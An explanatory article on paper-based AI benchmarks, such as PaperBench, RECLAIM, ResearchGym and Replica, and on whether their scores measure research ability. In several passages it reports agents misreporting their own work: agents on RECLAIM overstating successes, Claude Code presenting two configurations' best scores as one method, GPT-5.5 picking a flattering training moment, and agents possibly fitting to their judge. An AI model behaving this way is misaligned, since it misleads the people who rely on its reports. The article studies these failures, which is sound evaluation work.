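# Benchmarks built from published AI papers as measures of research ability

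## What a paper-based benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets people compare different systems on the same tasks. A paper-based benchmark takes its tasks from published AI research. Its builders choose a paper (the source paper), turn part of the work behind it into a task, and measure how far an AI system gets.

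The system being tested is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can read files, write code, start experiments and react to the results. The program around the model, called the scaffold or in some papers the "harness", supplies the prompts and tools and controls when a run ends. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score higher or lower with a different scaffold.

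The source papers come mostly from conferences, because AI researchers publish their main results at large annual meetings more than in journals. The leading conferences for machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept a minority. Most accepted papers are presented in a poster session. The organisers select a small fraction as "oral" papers, which are presented as talks, or "spotlight" papers, which rank just below and get a short talk or a specially marked poster, depending on the conference and the year.

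### Why benchmark builders turn to published papers

A test of research ability needs something to check the work against, and open-ended research rarely supplies it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out some or all of the steps from idea to manuscript, point out that a finished manuscript is weak evidence of a discovery. Its claim may rest on a feeble comparison, a run nobody can repeat, an invented citation, or one good result picked out of many attempts. A published paper is easier to work with. Experts have reviewed it, the authors have reported the numbers their method reached, and often they have released the code and data as well. (Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, so the vetting is mostly a judgement on the text.)

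*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes the advantages of building a benchmark from published papers. A paper's code repository already holds datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines, which are the earlier methods that a new one should beat. The baselines give a lower bound for the agent's score. The paper's own method, which the builders withhold from the agent and use as the reference solution, gives a soft upper bound. An agent's result can therefore be compared with results that human experts have already achieved. New papers also provide a continuing supply of tasks. The team started with 1,387 candidates, the most prominent papers at four 2025 conferences, which were recent enough that the models of the day had probably not trained on them.

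Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) considered every spotlight and oral paper from ICML 2024 for *PaperBench* because they wanted papers representative of contemporary AI research. Using published papers also let them write each rubric with the help of the paper's authors. A rubric is a tree of specific requirements against which a grader checks a submission.

Of the 26 benchmarks that Garikaparthi and colleagues compare, including their own, twelve draw on papers. Most of the others use code repositories, hand-written tasks, or Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. A hand-written task has no earlier results, so its builders must pay experts to attempt it to find out how hard it is. A human baseline is the score these experts get on the same task as the AI under similar conditions. A reference solution is a less exact comparison, because the researchers who produced it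 chose the problem themselves and did not work under those conditions.

Benchmarks use papers to make three kinds of task. In a replication task, such as those in PaperBench, the agent receives the text of a paper and must rebuild its experiments without the authors' code. Reproduction is a smaller job, which means rerunning existing code to see whether it gives the same results. In a withheld-method task, as in ResearchGym, the agent receives the paper's code with the new method removed and must find its own method that improves on the baselines. In a prediction or judging task, a model must pick which of several research ideas worked, or propose ideas for a judge to compare with what researchers later published.

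Benchmark builders differ on what a score shows. Starace and colleagues present their benchmark as a measure of AI engineering. They also suggest using it to measure model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tie safeguards to what the companies' models can do. Garikaparthi and colleagues aim to measure the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. A reader who sees only the headline number may go further than either group and conclude that the system can do AI research.

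### Construct validity

Nobody can measure research ability directly, the way one measures height. Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. The classic paper on it, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. One of its examples is the "ability to plan experiments". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

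The question of what a test measures arises when no single outcome or agreed set of tasks fully defines the quality of interest. It may not arise for an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and cares only whether the scores predict job performance, because a correlation settles that. Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example in which test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students mind failing more. Ambition is a poor explanation in this example because the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68),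 but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same pattern to AI. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should agree to some extent (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For paper-based benchmarks, the obvious alternative explanation for a high score is general coding skill. If scores on replication tasks closely tracked scores on ordinary programming tests, it would be hard to show that they measured research ability as something distinct from coding skill.

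*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two broad ways a test can miss its construct. It can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge uses needlessly hard prose and penalises poor readers. Similarly, an agent can fail because a software library will not install, so Garikaparthi and colleagues supply a prepared computing environment. The variance can also raise scores. Messick's example is a sight-reading exercise for musicians, some of whom already know the piece. A model that met the source paper during its training has much the same advantage.

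Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposes writing down the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, with all its assumptions, and then testing the assumptions that are most open to doubt. His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either a calculus course or a remedial one. The placement assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that the cutoff score is in the right place. Such an argument is "no stronger than its weakest links", so more evidence for an assumption nobody doubts adds little. A failed assumption may undermine only some of the conclusions drawn from the score. If the calculus instructor teaches the necessary algebra in class, the test becomes a poor guide to readiness for calculus but may still be a good test of algebra. If scores depend heavily on reading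 skill, the test is doubtful for both purposes.

AI researchers have been slow to examine whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure, which is known as construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024, before most paper-based benchmarks for agents appeared, but its framework fits them well. In that framework, a task represents a phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score supports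 a claim. For paper-based benchmarks, the phenomenon is research ability and the task may be to rebuild one paper's experiments, so getting from the score to a claim about research ability takes a large inference.

"Research ability" has no settled meaning. It might include choosing a problem, thinking of a method, building it, testing it fairly, and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that people who evaluate AI tend to go straight from a loose concept like this to a measuring instrument, doing little or no work to define exactly what the concept covers.

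The broader the claim drawn from a benchmark score, the stronger the evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook requires fairly little further evidence, since that ability can be observed directly. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires much more. The paper quotes Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score that fails to support the broad claim may therefore still support the modest one.

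### The argument from a score to research ability

Kane's procedure asks for the steps between "this agent scored well on tasks from a few published papers" and "this agent can do AI research". The inference needs five premises:

1. The tasks demand research and not only engineering.
2. The source papers represent AI research and are numerous enough.
3. The model did not already have the answer.
4. The score tracks real success.
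5. Success on these tasks carries over to research whose answer nobody knows.

Three of these premises correspond to inferences that *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, identifies in validity arguments generally: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance in the test setting as a whole, and from there to performance in the real world. The premises about research and about prior answers rule out other explanations of a good score, as Cronbach and Meehl ruled out ambition.

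An invented example shows what each premise contributes. A company runs its agent once on each task in a benchmark of twenty withheld-method tasks. A run passes if the agent's method beats the best baseline, and twelve runs pass. The company reports a pass rate (the share of runs that meet every condition for success) of 60% and announces, "Our agent can solve 60% of AI research problems."

Suppose someone reads the code from the twelve successful runs and finds no new methods in it. The agent trained the old baselines for longer and adjusted their settings until the results improved. Every pass is real and the agent is plainly useful, but the 60% score measures how often careful tuning beats a published baseline. Whether tuning counts as research is partly a question of definition, so the missing step that Wallach and colleagues criticize is a problem here.

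Or suppose the methods are new, but the builders chose only papers whose experiments finish within a day on one graphics processor. The score then covers small experiments with a clear numerical target, and leaves out theory, large training runs and any work whose value is hard to put in a number. Twenty papers is also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all suitable papers, twelve passes would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, by the usual 95% confidence interval.

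The dates of the papers could matter more. Suppose ten of them came out before the model's training cutoff, the date after which little or nothing entered its training data, and ten came out later. Suppose also that the agent passed nine of the older tasks and three of the newer ones. The gap suggests contamination, meaning that the model had access to the answers, either through its training data or during the run. The pass rate on the newer tasks alone is 30%. That may not be the agent's true rate on unfamiliar problems, because the older tasks may also have been easier, but the overall 60% can no longer be taken as that rate.

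The score may be wrong. If four of the twelve passing runs used the test data to choose their settings, or altered the evaluation script, only eight successes remain and the rate falls to 40%. Scores are also sometimes too low, as when a grading script rejects a sound solution because it saved its results in an unexpected format. If an LLM judge (a language model that grades submissions in place of a human expert) assigns the grade, its errors also affect the score.

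Finally, suppose the methods are new, the sample of papers is fair and large enough, there is no contamination, and the grading is honest. The agent still worked on problems that other people had picked, with the dataset and the measure of success given. It could also count on a better method existing, since a conference had published one. Researchers on an open problem have no such assurance, and some of their skill lies in deciding what to try and when to give up. If that skill is largely separate, the 60% measures performance on set problems with known solutions and is weak evidence of ability in other research. As with Kane's algebra test, this would undermine only the broader claim, and the company could still truthfully say that its agent often improves on published baselines. Contamination would be more serious, because an agent that remembers the published method has not shown that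 it can find one.

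## Replicating a published paper from scratch

The most direct way to turn a paper into a test is to require its replication. Later benchmarks of this kind are usually compared with PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues built at OpenAI. Readers need to know PaperBench's scoring rules to understand its scores.

### How PaperBench works

The benchmark consists of twenty ICML 2024 papers on twelve topics, including reinforcement learning, robustness and probabilistic methods. Its builders estimate that a human expert would need at least several days to replicate each paper. The agent receives the paper and an addendum, which contains clarifications from the paper's authors and marks some parts of the paper as outside the task. The agent may use the internet, except for blocked sites such as the authors' repository.

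The agent writes all the code and adds a script that runs the experiments from start to finish. When it stops, the builders copy its work to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. Only results from this run count, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a results file. The rerun also exposes code that depends on something the agent installed by hand. The builders allowed the script twelve hours, but the agents' scripts finished in five and a half minutes on average, which suggests that most attempted only a fraction of the original experiments.

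Each paper's rubric starts with the broadest requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This divides into requirements for the individual contributions, which divide further until each end point, or leaf, is a single requirement that an expert who knows the paper could check in under fifteen minutes. The twenty rubrics have 8,316 leaves in all. They range from 94 to 2,551 entries, and each took several weeks to finish. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter.

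There are three types of leaf:

- A code development leaf passes if the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something, such as generating a named model's predictions on a particular dataset.
- An execution leaf passes if the script actually ran a given experiment and recorded its scores.
- A result match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for instance that removing one part of the method lowers the average score in every setup.

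An LLM judge marks each leaf as a pass or a fail. It reads the source code to grade code leaves, and the logs and output files to grade result leaves. A later section covers the judge's accuracy.

Matching the results would be enough to define a replication. Starace and colleagues added the other leaves to give agents credit for partial progress and to make scores rise gradually as models improve. A middling score can therefore mean different things, as a small calculation shows.

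### A score worked by hand

Suppose a rubric divides a paper into two contributions. Contribution A has weight 2 and contribution B has weight 1, because A matters more to the paper. Under A there is a code leaf with weight 1, an execution leaf with weight 1 and a result leaf with weight 2. The agent wrote correct code for A and ran it, but the numbers came out wrong. A's score is the weighted average of its leaves:

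(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5

B also has one leaf of each type, this time with equal weights. The code is correct, but the script never ran it, so one leaf of three passes and B scores 0.33. The score for the whole paper is the weighted average of the two contributions:

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.33) / (2 + 1) = 0.44

The agent has a replication score of 44% but has not confirmed any findings. Another agent that replicated B completely and wrote only the code for A would score 50%, just six points more, although it would have confirmed one of the paper's two results. The weights also reflect how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet, so an easy leaf can count as much as a difficult one.

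Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code leaves. The agent in the example passed both of its code leaves, so its submission would score 100% on this variant instead of 44%.

### Scores at release and the effect of the scaffold

The best average score at release in 2025 was 21.0%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.2%, and four other models scored 6.0% or less. All six models are now several generations old, but the experiments with them still show how much a replication score depends on things other than the model.

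The builders first used a simple scaffold, BasicAgent, which lets the model stop at any time. When they read the logs, they found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting that it had either finished or met a problem it could not solve. They then tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
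|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score, lowered Claude's and reversed their order. Anyone who saw the results for only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model replicates papers better, or at least one that held only for that scaffold. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have led again if they had removed the option of stopping without changing the prompts.

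### The human baseline

Eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. They worked part-time for up to four weeks with the same materials as the agents, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the most successful attempt at each paper continued.

On the three papers that human experts worked on for a full 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led for most of the first day because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it improved little after that hour, and the experts overtook it after 24 hours. The human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because the experts were still reading the paper.

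The comparison favours the humans in some ways. Their score is the best of three attempts by people who chose the papers they felt most confident about, while the curve for o1 averages repeated runs. The comparison also covers only three papers. The human baseline is perhaps more useful for interpreting scores. If specialists with two days of working time satisfied well under half of the weighted requirements, a score of 50% could be impressive, and a competent researcher would not score near 100% in that time.

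### Newer scores

Many later scores come from the code-only variant. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 63.7% for GPT-5.2, 63.5% for Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 and 47.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Smaller models do about as well with scaffolds built to turn papers into code. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, practically tied with the 73.5% that another scaffold, DeepCode, reached with the same model.

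The 73% is a code-only score and the 21% from 2025 is a score on the full benchmark, so the two don't show that replication ability has more than tripled. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its results on the two were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the full score. A code-only score of 73% would correspond to about 38% on the full benchmark, according to the straight line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's results. That is a rough guess at best, because a line fitted to one old model may not hold for a new one.

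Scores that include the rerun are harder to find. In the system card released with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI used ten of the twenty papers, with one attempt at each and no web browsing. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, lists the scores as 24% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI put GPT-5.2, released a month later, one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 40% is not directly comparable to the human 41.4%, because the humans worked on a different and smaller set of papers.

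OpenAI then changed its tests, and its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 listed three tests of a model's ability to improve AI systems, none of them PaperBench. In July, OpenAI revised the set for GPT-5.6 to include more realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models can attempt, and again PaperBench was not included. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned two other tests. Models were already scoring near the maximum on one, and the other had some problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. The late 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do a year later.

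### Partial credit and complete success

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate and more recent benchmark with a similar name, has 93 tasks from several scientific disciplines. It reports both a partial score and the share of tasks on which the agent scored above 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial score, at 59%, but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks (14%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was almost level, at 58% and 13%. Both did better on modelling and execution than on validation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 73% on modelling and 53% on validation. Average partial scores also varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

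A gap like the one between 59% and 14% can arise when errors compound across steps. If an experiment has ten steps and an agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete 80% of the steps on average but the whole experiment only about 11% of the time. Researchers mostly need the whole experiment, because one wrong step can make the final result meaningless.

The same gap was wider in an earlier benchmark, *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which drew 461 tasks from 51 papers at NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code repository with the relevant scripts removed. It must then design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion. These are not strictly replication tasks, because the agent may not read the paper.

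To make so many tasks, the team used a language model to find the research questions, methods and outcomes in each paper. An agent then searched the authors' code for the scripts that produced each outcome, and the team ran those scripts in a clean environment to check them. A short human review followed. Each task's reference answer has a list of design choices, a set of code changes and a conclusion, which give 12,737 separately graded items across all tasks. This takes much less work than writing each rubric with an author over several weeks, but it ties grading to the original authors' experimental design, so a different sound design could lose marks.

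The most successful agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, met 18% of the design criteria and 20% of the implementation criteria, and 21% of its conclusions were correct. It got everything right, with code that ran, on 0.5% of tasks, or about two out of more than 400. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met more of the implementation criteria (35%) but fewer of the design criteria (16%), and it completed 0.4% of tasks. The agents' most common faults were leaving components out of the code and setting up the software environment incorrectly. Both models date from early 2025, so the 0.5% is not a measure of what agents can do now.

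### What the authors' code is worth

Rerunning existing code has become fairly easy for agents. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a reproduction benchmark, no agent scored above 21% in 2024. A model released in late 2025 reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, and many papers have no such code.

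*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this difference. It sorts 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 into three groups by what their authors released. For "Run" papers, the agent gets the code, data and trained model. For "Retrain" papers, the trained model is missing, so the agent has to train it. For "Reimplement" papers, there is no code, so the agent has to implement the method from the paper's description, as in PaperBench.

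The RECLAIM team fixed one target number for each paper in advance, taken from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For one paper on adapting image-and-text models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. The agent must run the experiment itself and reach the target within a stated tolerance. Its computing budget is estimated separately for each paper and can be up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. The agent gets no credit for the paper's other experiments, which makes RECLAIM narrower than PaperBench but its pass rate easier to interpret.

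Four agents attempted each paper once. The highest success rate was 41% on Run papers, 27% on Retrain papers and 15% on Reimplement papers, which come without code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% on Run papers to 12% on Reimplement papers, a drop too large to put down to chance. Its drop from Run to Retrain could easily be chance. Across all four agents, 13 of 132 attempts on Reimplement papers succeeded.

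Some of that drop may come from the papers themselves, because authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully. Nobody has tested the same papers with and without the code. RECLAIM also has no human baseline. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort in which people tried to replicate 255 papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). That rate is much higher, but the papers were older and the conditions were different. Salunkhe's team also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so RECLAIM does not measure the best agents available when it appeared in September 2026.

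Salunkhe and colleagues' account of how the agents failed will probably stay relevant longer than the rates. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of those were the agent's fault, since random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper could have the same effect.

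Attempts seldom failed for lack of computing time. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with the largest budget, the agents used 6% of it, and one attempt in 48 succeeded. Starace and colleagues saw agents stop early in 2025, and these models still did.

The agents also often misjudged their own results. They reported success in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed 73. The grader was a separate language model that traced each number back to the run that produced it. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, of which the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader found 27. Being unable to tell whether an experiment worked is a serious handicap for a researcher, and it would matter more on a new question, where there is no published number to check against.

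### Training an agent to replicate

If replication needs skills beyond coding, an agent should be able to get better at replication without getting better at coding. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, where they built a set of tasks called Replica and used it to train an agent called Faraday.

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to produce that figure by running the experiment. It has one hour and the use of one-seventh of a graphics processor, which is often far less compute than the original experiment used. In those cases, it must find a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5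 then inspects the work and scores it on five points: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and scientific honesty.

Faraday is a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, that delegates coding to a much larger one, GPT-5.5. In training, it attempted each task eight times. The judge scored the attempts, and the training procedure made the choices behind the better ones more likely. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

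Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. Its average score there was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's when GPT-5.5 worked alone. It also won on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those. Before training, the same small model with the same access to GPT-5.5 was the weakest agent. GPT-5.5 did the coding both before and after training, so the improvement must have come from the small model's decisions about what to ask for and how to use the results. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds did not close the gap.

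One task, reproducing a figure from a 2002 paper on neural networks that learn to produce precisely timed signals, shows what those decisions look like. At first the networks did not learn. When Faraday's coding tool began setting the network's connections by hand to produce the right signal, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 working alone chose starting values that pushed the network towards the right behaviour, then picked a moment in training when the output looked good. Both produced a plausible figure, but only Faraday had tested the paper's claim. Falck and colleagues chose this example from the tasks where Faraday won by the largest margins, so it shows the kind of difference Faraday's training made, not how often it occurred.

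The judge is the weak point. Faraday trained on its scores, and the same judge then compared Faraday with its rivals, so some of Faraday's lead may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues asked 20 researchers to rank attempts for comparison. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the judge's agreement with the humans was 0.19. The humans' agreement with one another was only 0.30, although the team had picked tasks that were hard to judge. In a second study, the humans preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 attempts that the judge had rated far above the competition. This supports the judge on clear cases but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish that people would prefer Faraday on average.

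### Does replication demand research?

The first premise in the argument from a score to research ability was that the tasks require research, not only engineering. Falck and colleagues defend this premise for replication tasks. They argue that a paper is a compressed account of the work behind it and always leaves out details, so whoever replicates it has to guess what is missing, run something, see that the result is off, and then think of possible reasons and test them. That is a small research project, even if the answer is already published. They add that many human researchers begin their careers by replicating existing results.

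General coding skill does not fully explain the scores. Faraday improved with an unchanged coding tool. In RECLAIM, successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the new component against a figure in the paper before spending their computing time. The most common mistake was skipping this check, which an agent can do even if it writes excellent code.

The objection is that the paper supplies most of what makes research hard. Someone else has chosen the question, invented the method and shown that it works. How much each benchmark gives away varies:

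| Benchmark | Method | Authors' code | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Full description, with clarifications | Withheld | In the paper |
| RECLAIM | Full description | Supplied if released | In the paper |
| EXP-Bench | Outline | Supplied with parts removed | Withheld |
| Replica | Full description | Not supplied | Figure removed, text left in |

The expected result may be the most valuable of these. An agent given the target can tell when its code is wrong and keep making changes until the number agrees. On an open question, a surprising result might be a bug or a discovery, and telling them apart is a large part of a researcher's work. A known target may also lead an agent to work backwards from it, as GPT-5.5 did with the timed signals. PaperBench's addendum makes the grading fairer, but it weakens the case further by filling the gaps that, according to Falck and colleagues,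 make replication resemble research.

Some failures have little to do with research. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's failures on RECLAIM's Run papers occurred because software packages had no prebuilt version for the type of processor in the team's machines. Solving such problems is useful, and human researchers lose days to them, but failing to solve them is not evidence about an agent's scientific judgement.

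Both sides are partly right. A complete replication without the authors' code is good evidence of some research skills, such as building a method, testing it fairly and noticing that something is wrong. But it hardly tests choosing a problem or thinking of a method, which are also part of research. Messick called this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. How well replication measures research ability also depends on which score is used. Matching a paper's result in a clean rerun is evidence of experimental skill, while a code-only score of 73% is evidence of the ability to turn a description into a program, which is much closer to engineering.

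Falck and colleagues tried to make their tasks test more of the missing skills. They had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on papers in their collection, half with a different dataset and half with a different claim, so the agent had no published figure to aim for. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20. Nobody has checked the judge against human opinion on such tasks, and Falck and colleagues say the result needs further work. Even in these variations, the agent starts from a method that the paper's authors invented.

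## Improving on a published method that has been removed

A withheld-method task tests whether an agent can think of a method that works, which replication does not test. The agent's method must beat the baselines or, in stricter versions, the removed method.

### Taking the method out

For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues start from the repository released with a paper. They delete all code for the paper's new method but keep the scripts that fetch the data, the evaluation code, the baselines and a fixed set of software versions. They also write a short description of the research goal and its constraints, with a results table that lists the baselines' scores and leaves blanks for the agent's method.

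Deleting code can break something the method needed, which would make the published score an unfair comparison. To rule this out, the team put each method back into the stripped repository and reran it, which reproduced the paper's scores with small deviations. Deletion can also leave traces that reveal the method, such as a comment or a setting, so people checked that no hints remained and that the starter code ran. The agent may search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

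*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes less of the code. It deletes the source paper's contribution but leaves the missing functions declared, and the rest of the program still calls them. The agent therefore knows where the missing part belongs and what its inputs and outputs must be. It may edit only the files that held the contribution. This reveals some of the design, since deciding which part of a system to change is often much of the idea. However, every submission fits into a system that already works, and the benchmark's builders can run it against the original code instead of relying on the source paper's reported results.

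### One win in fifteen runs

ResearchGym has five tasks with a total of 39 sub-tasks. A sub-task is usually a different dataset or setting, and each task has one primary sub-task that the agent should focus on. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. The table gives one measure for each primary sub-task, and higher is always better.

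| Task | Strongest baseline | Agent's best run | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units for a language model (F1 score) | 83.50 | 42.25 | 84.90 |
| Matching images to text (recall, %) | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| Explaining predictions made from time series (attribution score) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
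| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning (average return) | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Scores given as a share of the published result make this look better than it was. In the first task, the agent scored 80.42, which is 91% of the published accuracy, but the baseline reaches 99%. The agent had the baseline's code from the start, so it would have scored higher by submitting that code unchanged.

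The one win came on the time-series task, which is to identify which moments in a series of measurements led a model to its prediction. The source paper was an ICML spotlight. The agent's method used the margin by which the model preferred its answer, and added two kinds of smoothing to steady the result. This approach was different from the paper's and complementary to it. The agent was also unusually disciplined in this run, tracking its results, making targeted changes and recovering from errors.

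However, the win came from only one of the task's two versions of the attribution score. The agent beat the baseline by 31% on that version and fell 8% short of it on the other. The 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is the average of the two. If a win had required a gain on both, the agent would have won none of its 15 runs.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested several explanations for the failures. Performance levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries. A lack of good ideas did not fully explain the failures either. In a separate test, the agent received a short description of the published method's idea, without code or settings, and still finished below the baselines. On the reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea correctly and wrote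 a program for it, but the part that should have generated new training data never produced any, and the average return was 71.

The team concludes that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. That is plausible, but it rests on few runs. The hint also did help on the text-splitting task, where the agent came much closer to the published score than in any run without the hint.

The agent was also weak at coming up with ideas. Its methods had different names but were mostly variations on one approach per task. In more than 20 runs on the first task, every method combined the same type of small trainable add-on with the same type of penalty for changing important weights. The agent usually settled on an approach early, often one suggested by the baselines, and then adjusted it. For the text-splitting task, the agent wrote text-matching rules every time, whereas the authors had built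 a new dataset from thousands of documents they collected.

Other failures came from poor experimental habits. Agents changed several things at once, so they could not tell what had helped, and they started compute-intensive runs before checking that the code worked. After one agent's training run crashed, it noticed that the log file's timestamp was stuck, but it decided that the output was probably delayed and waited eight hours in all. Agents were also overconfident. One described its work as "in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

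Two commercial scaffolds, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, had similar problems. Claude Code also misreported a result on the image-matching task. It ran one configuration that scored 79% at finding text for images and 0.1% at finding images for text, and another that did the reverse. It then presented the two good scores as the results of a single method. The team noticed this and discarded the result.

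### FrontierCS 2 and the rule that every measure must pass

All the models tested on ResearchGym date from 2025. Mang and colleagues tested 12 newer agents on FrontierCS 2 in October 2026. This benchmark has 48 tasks and a stricter standard than ResearchGym, because an agent must beat the authors' own code, not only the baselines.

The agent has five hours and no internet access. It may submit changes to the code at any time. A grading program on a separate machine runs each submission on a set of development workloads, then returns a score and the number of workloads on which the submission met each requirement. The agent never sees the grading code, the authors' code or the final test suite, which adds new cases such as different random seeds, database queries or input graphs. At the end, the agent chooses one submission to count as its final result. In ResearchGym, by contrast, the agent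 can run the real grader as often as it likes, so it can adjust its method to the same scores that determine its result.

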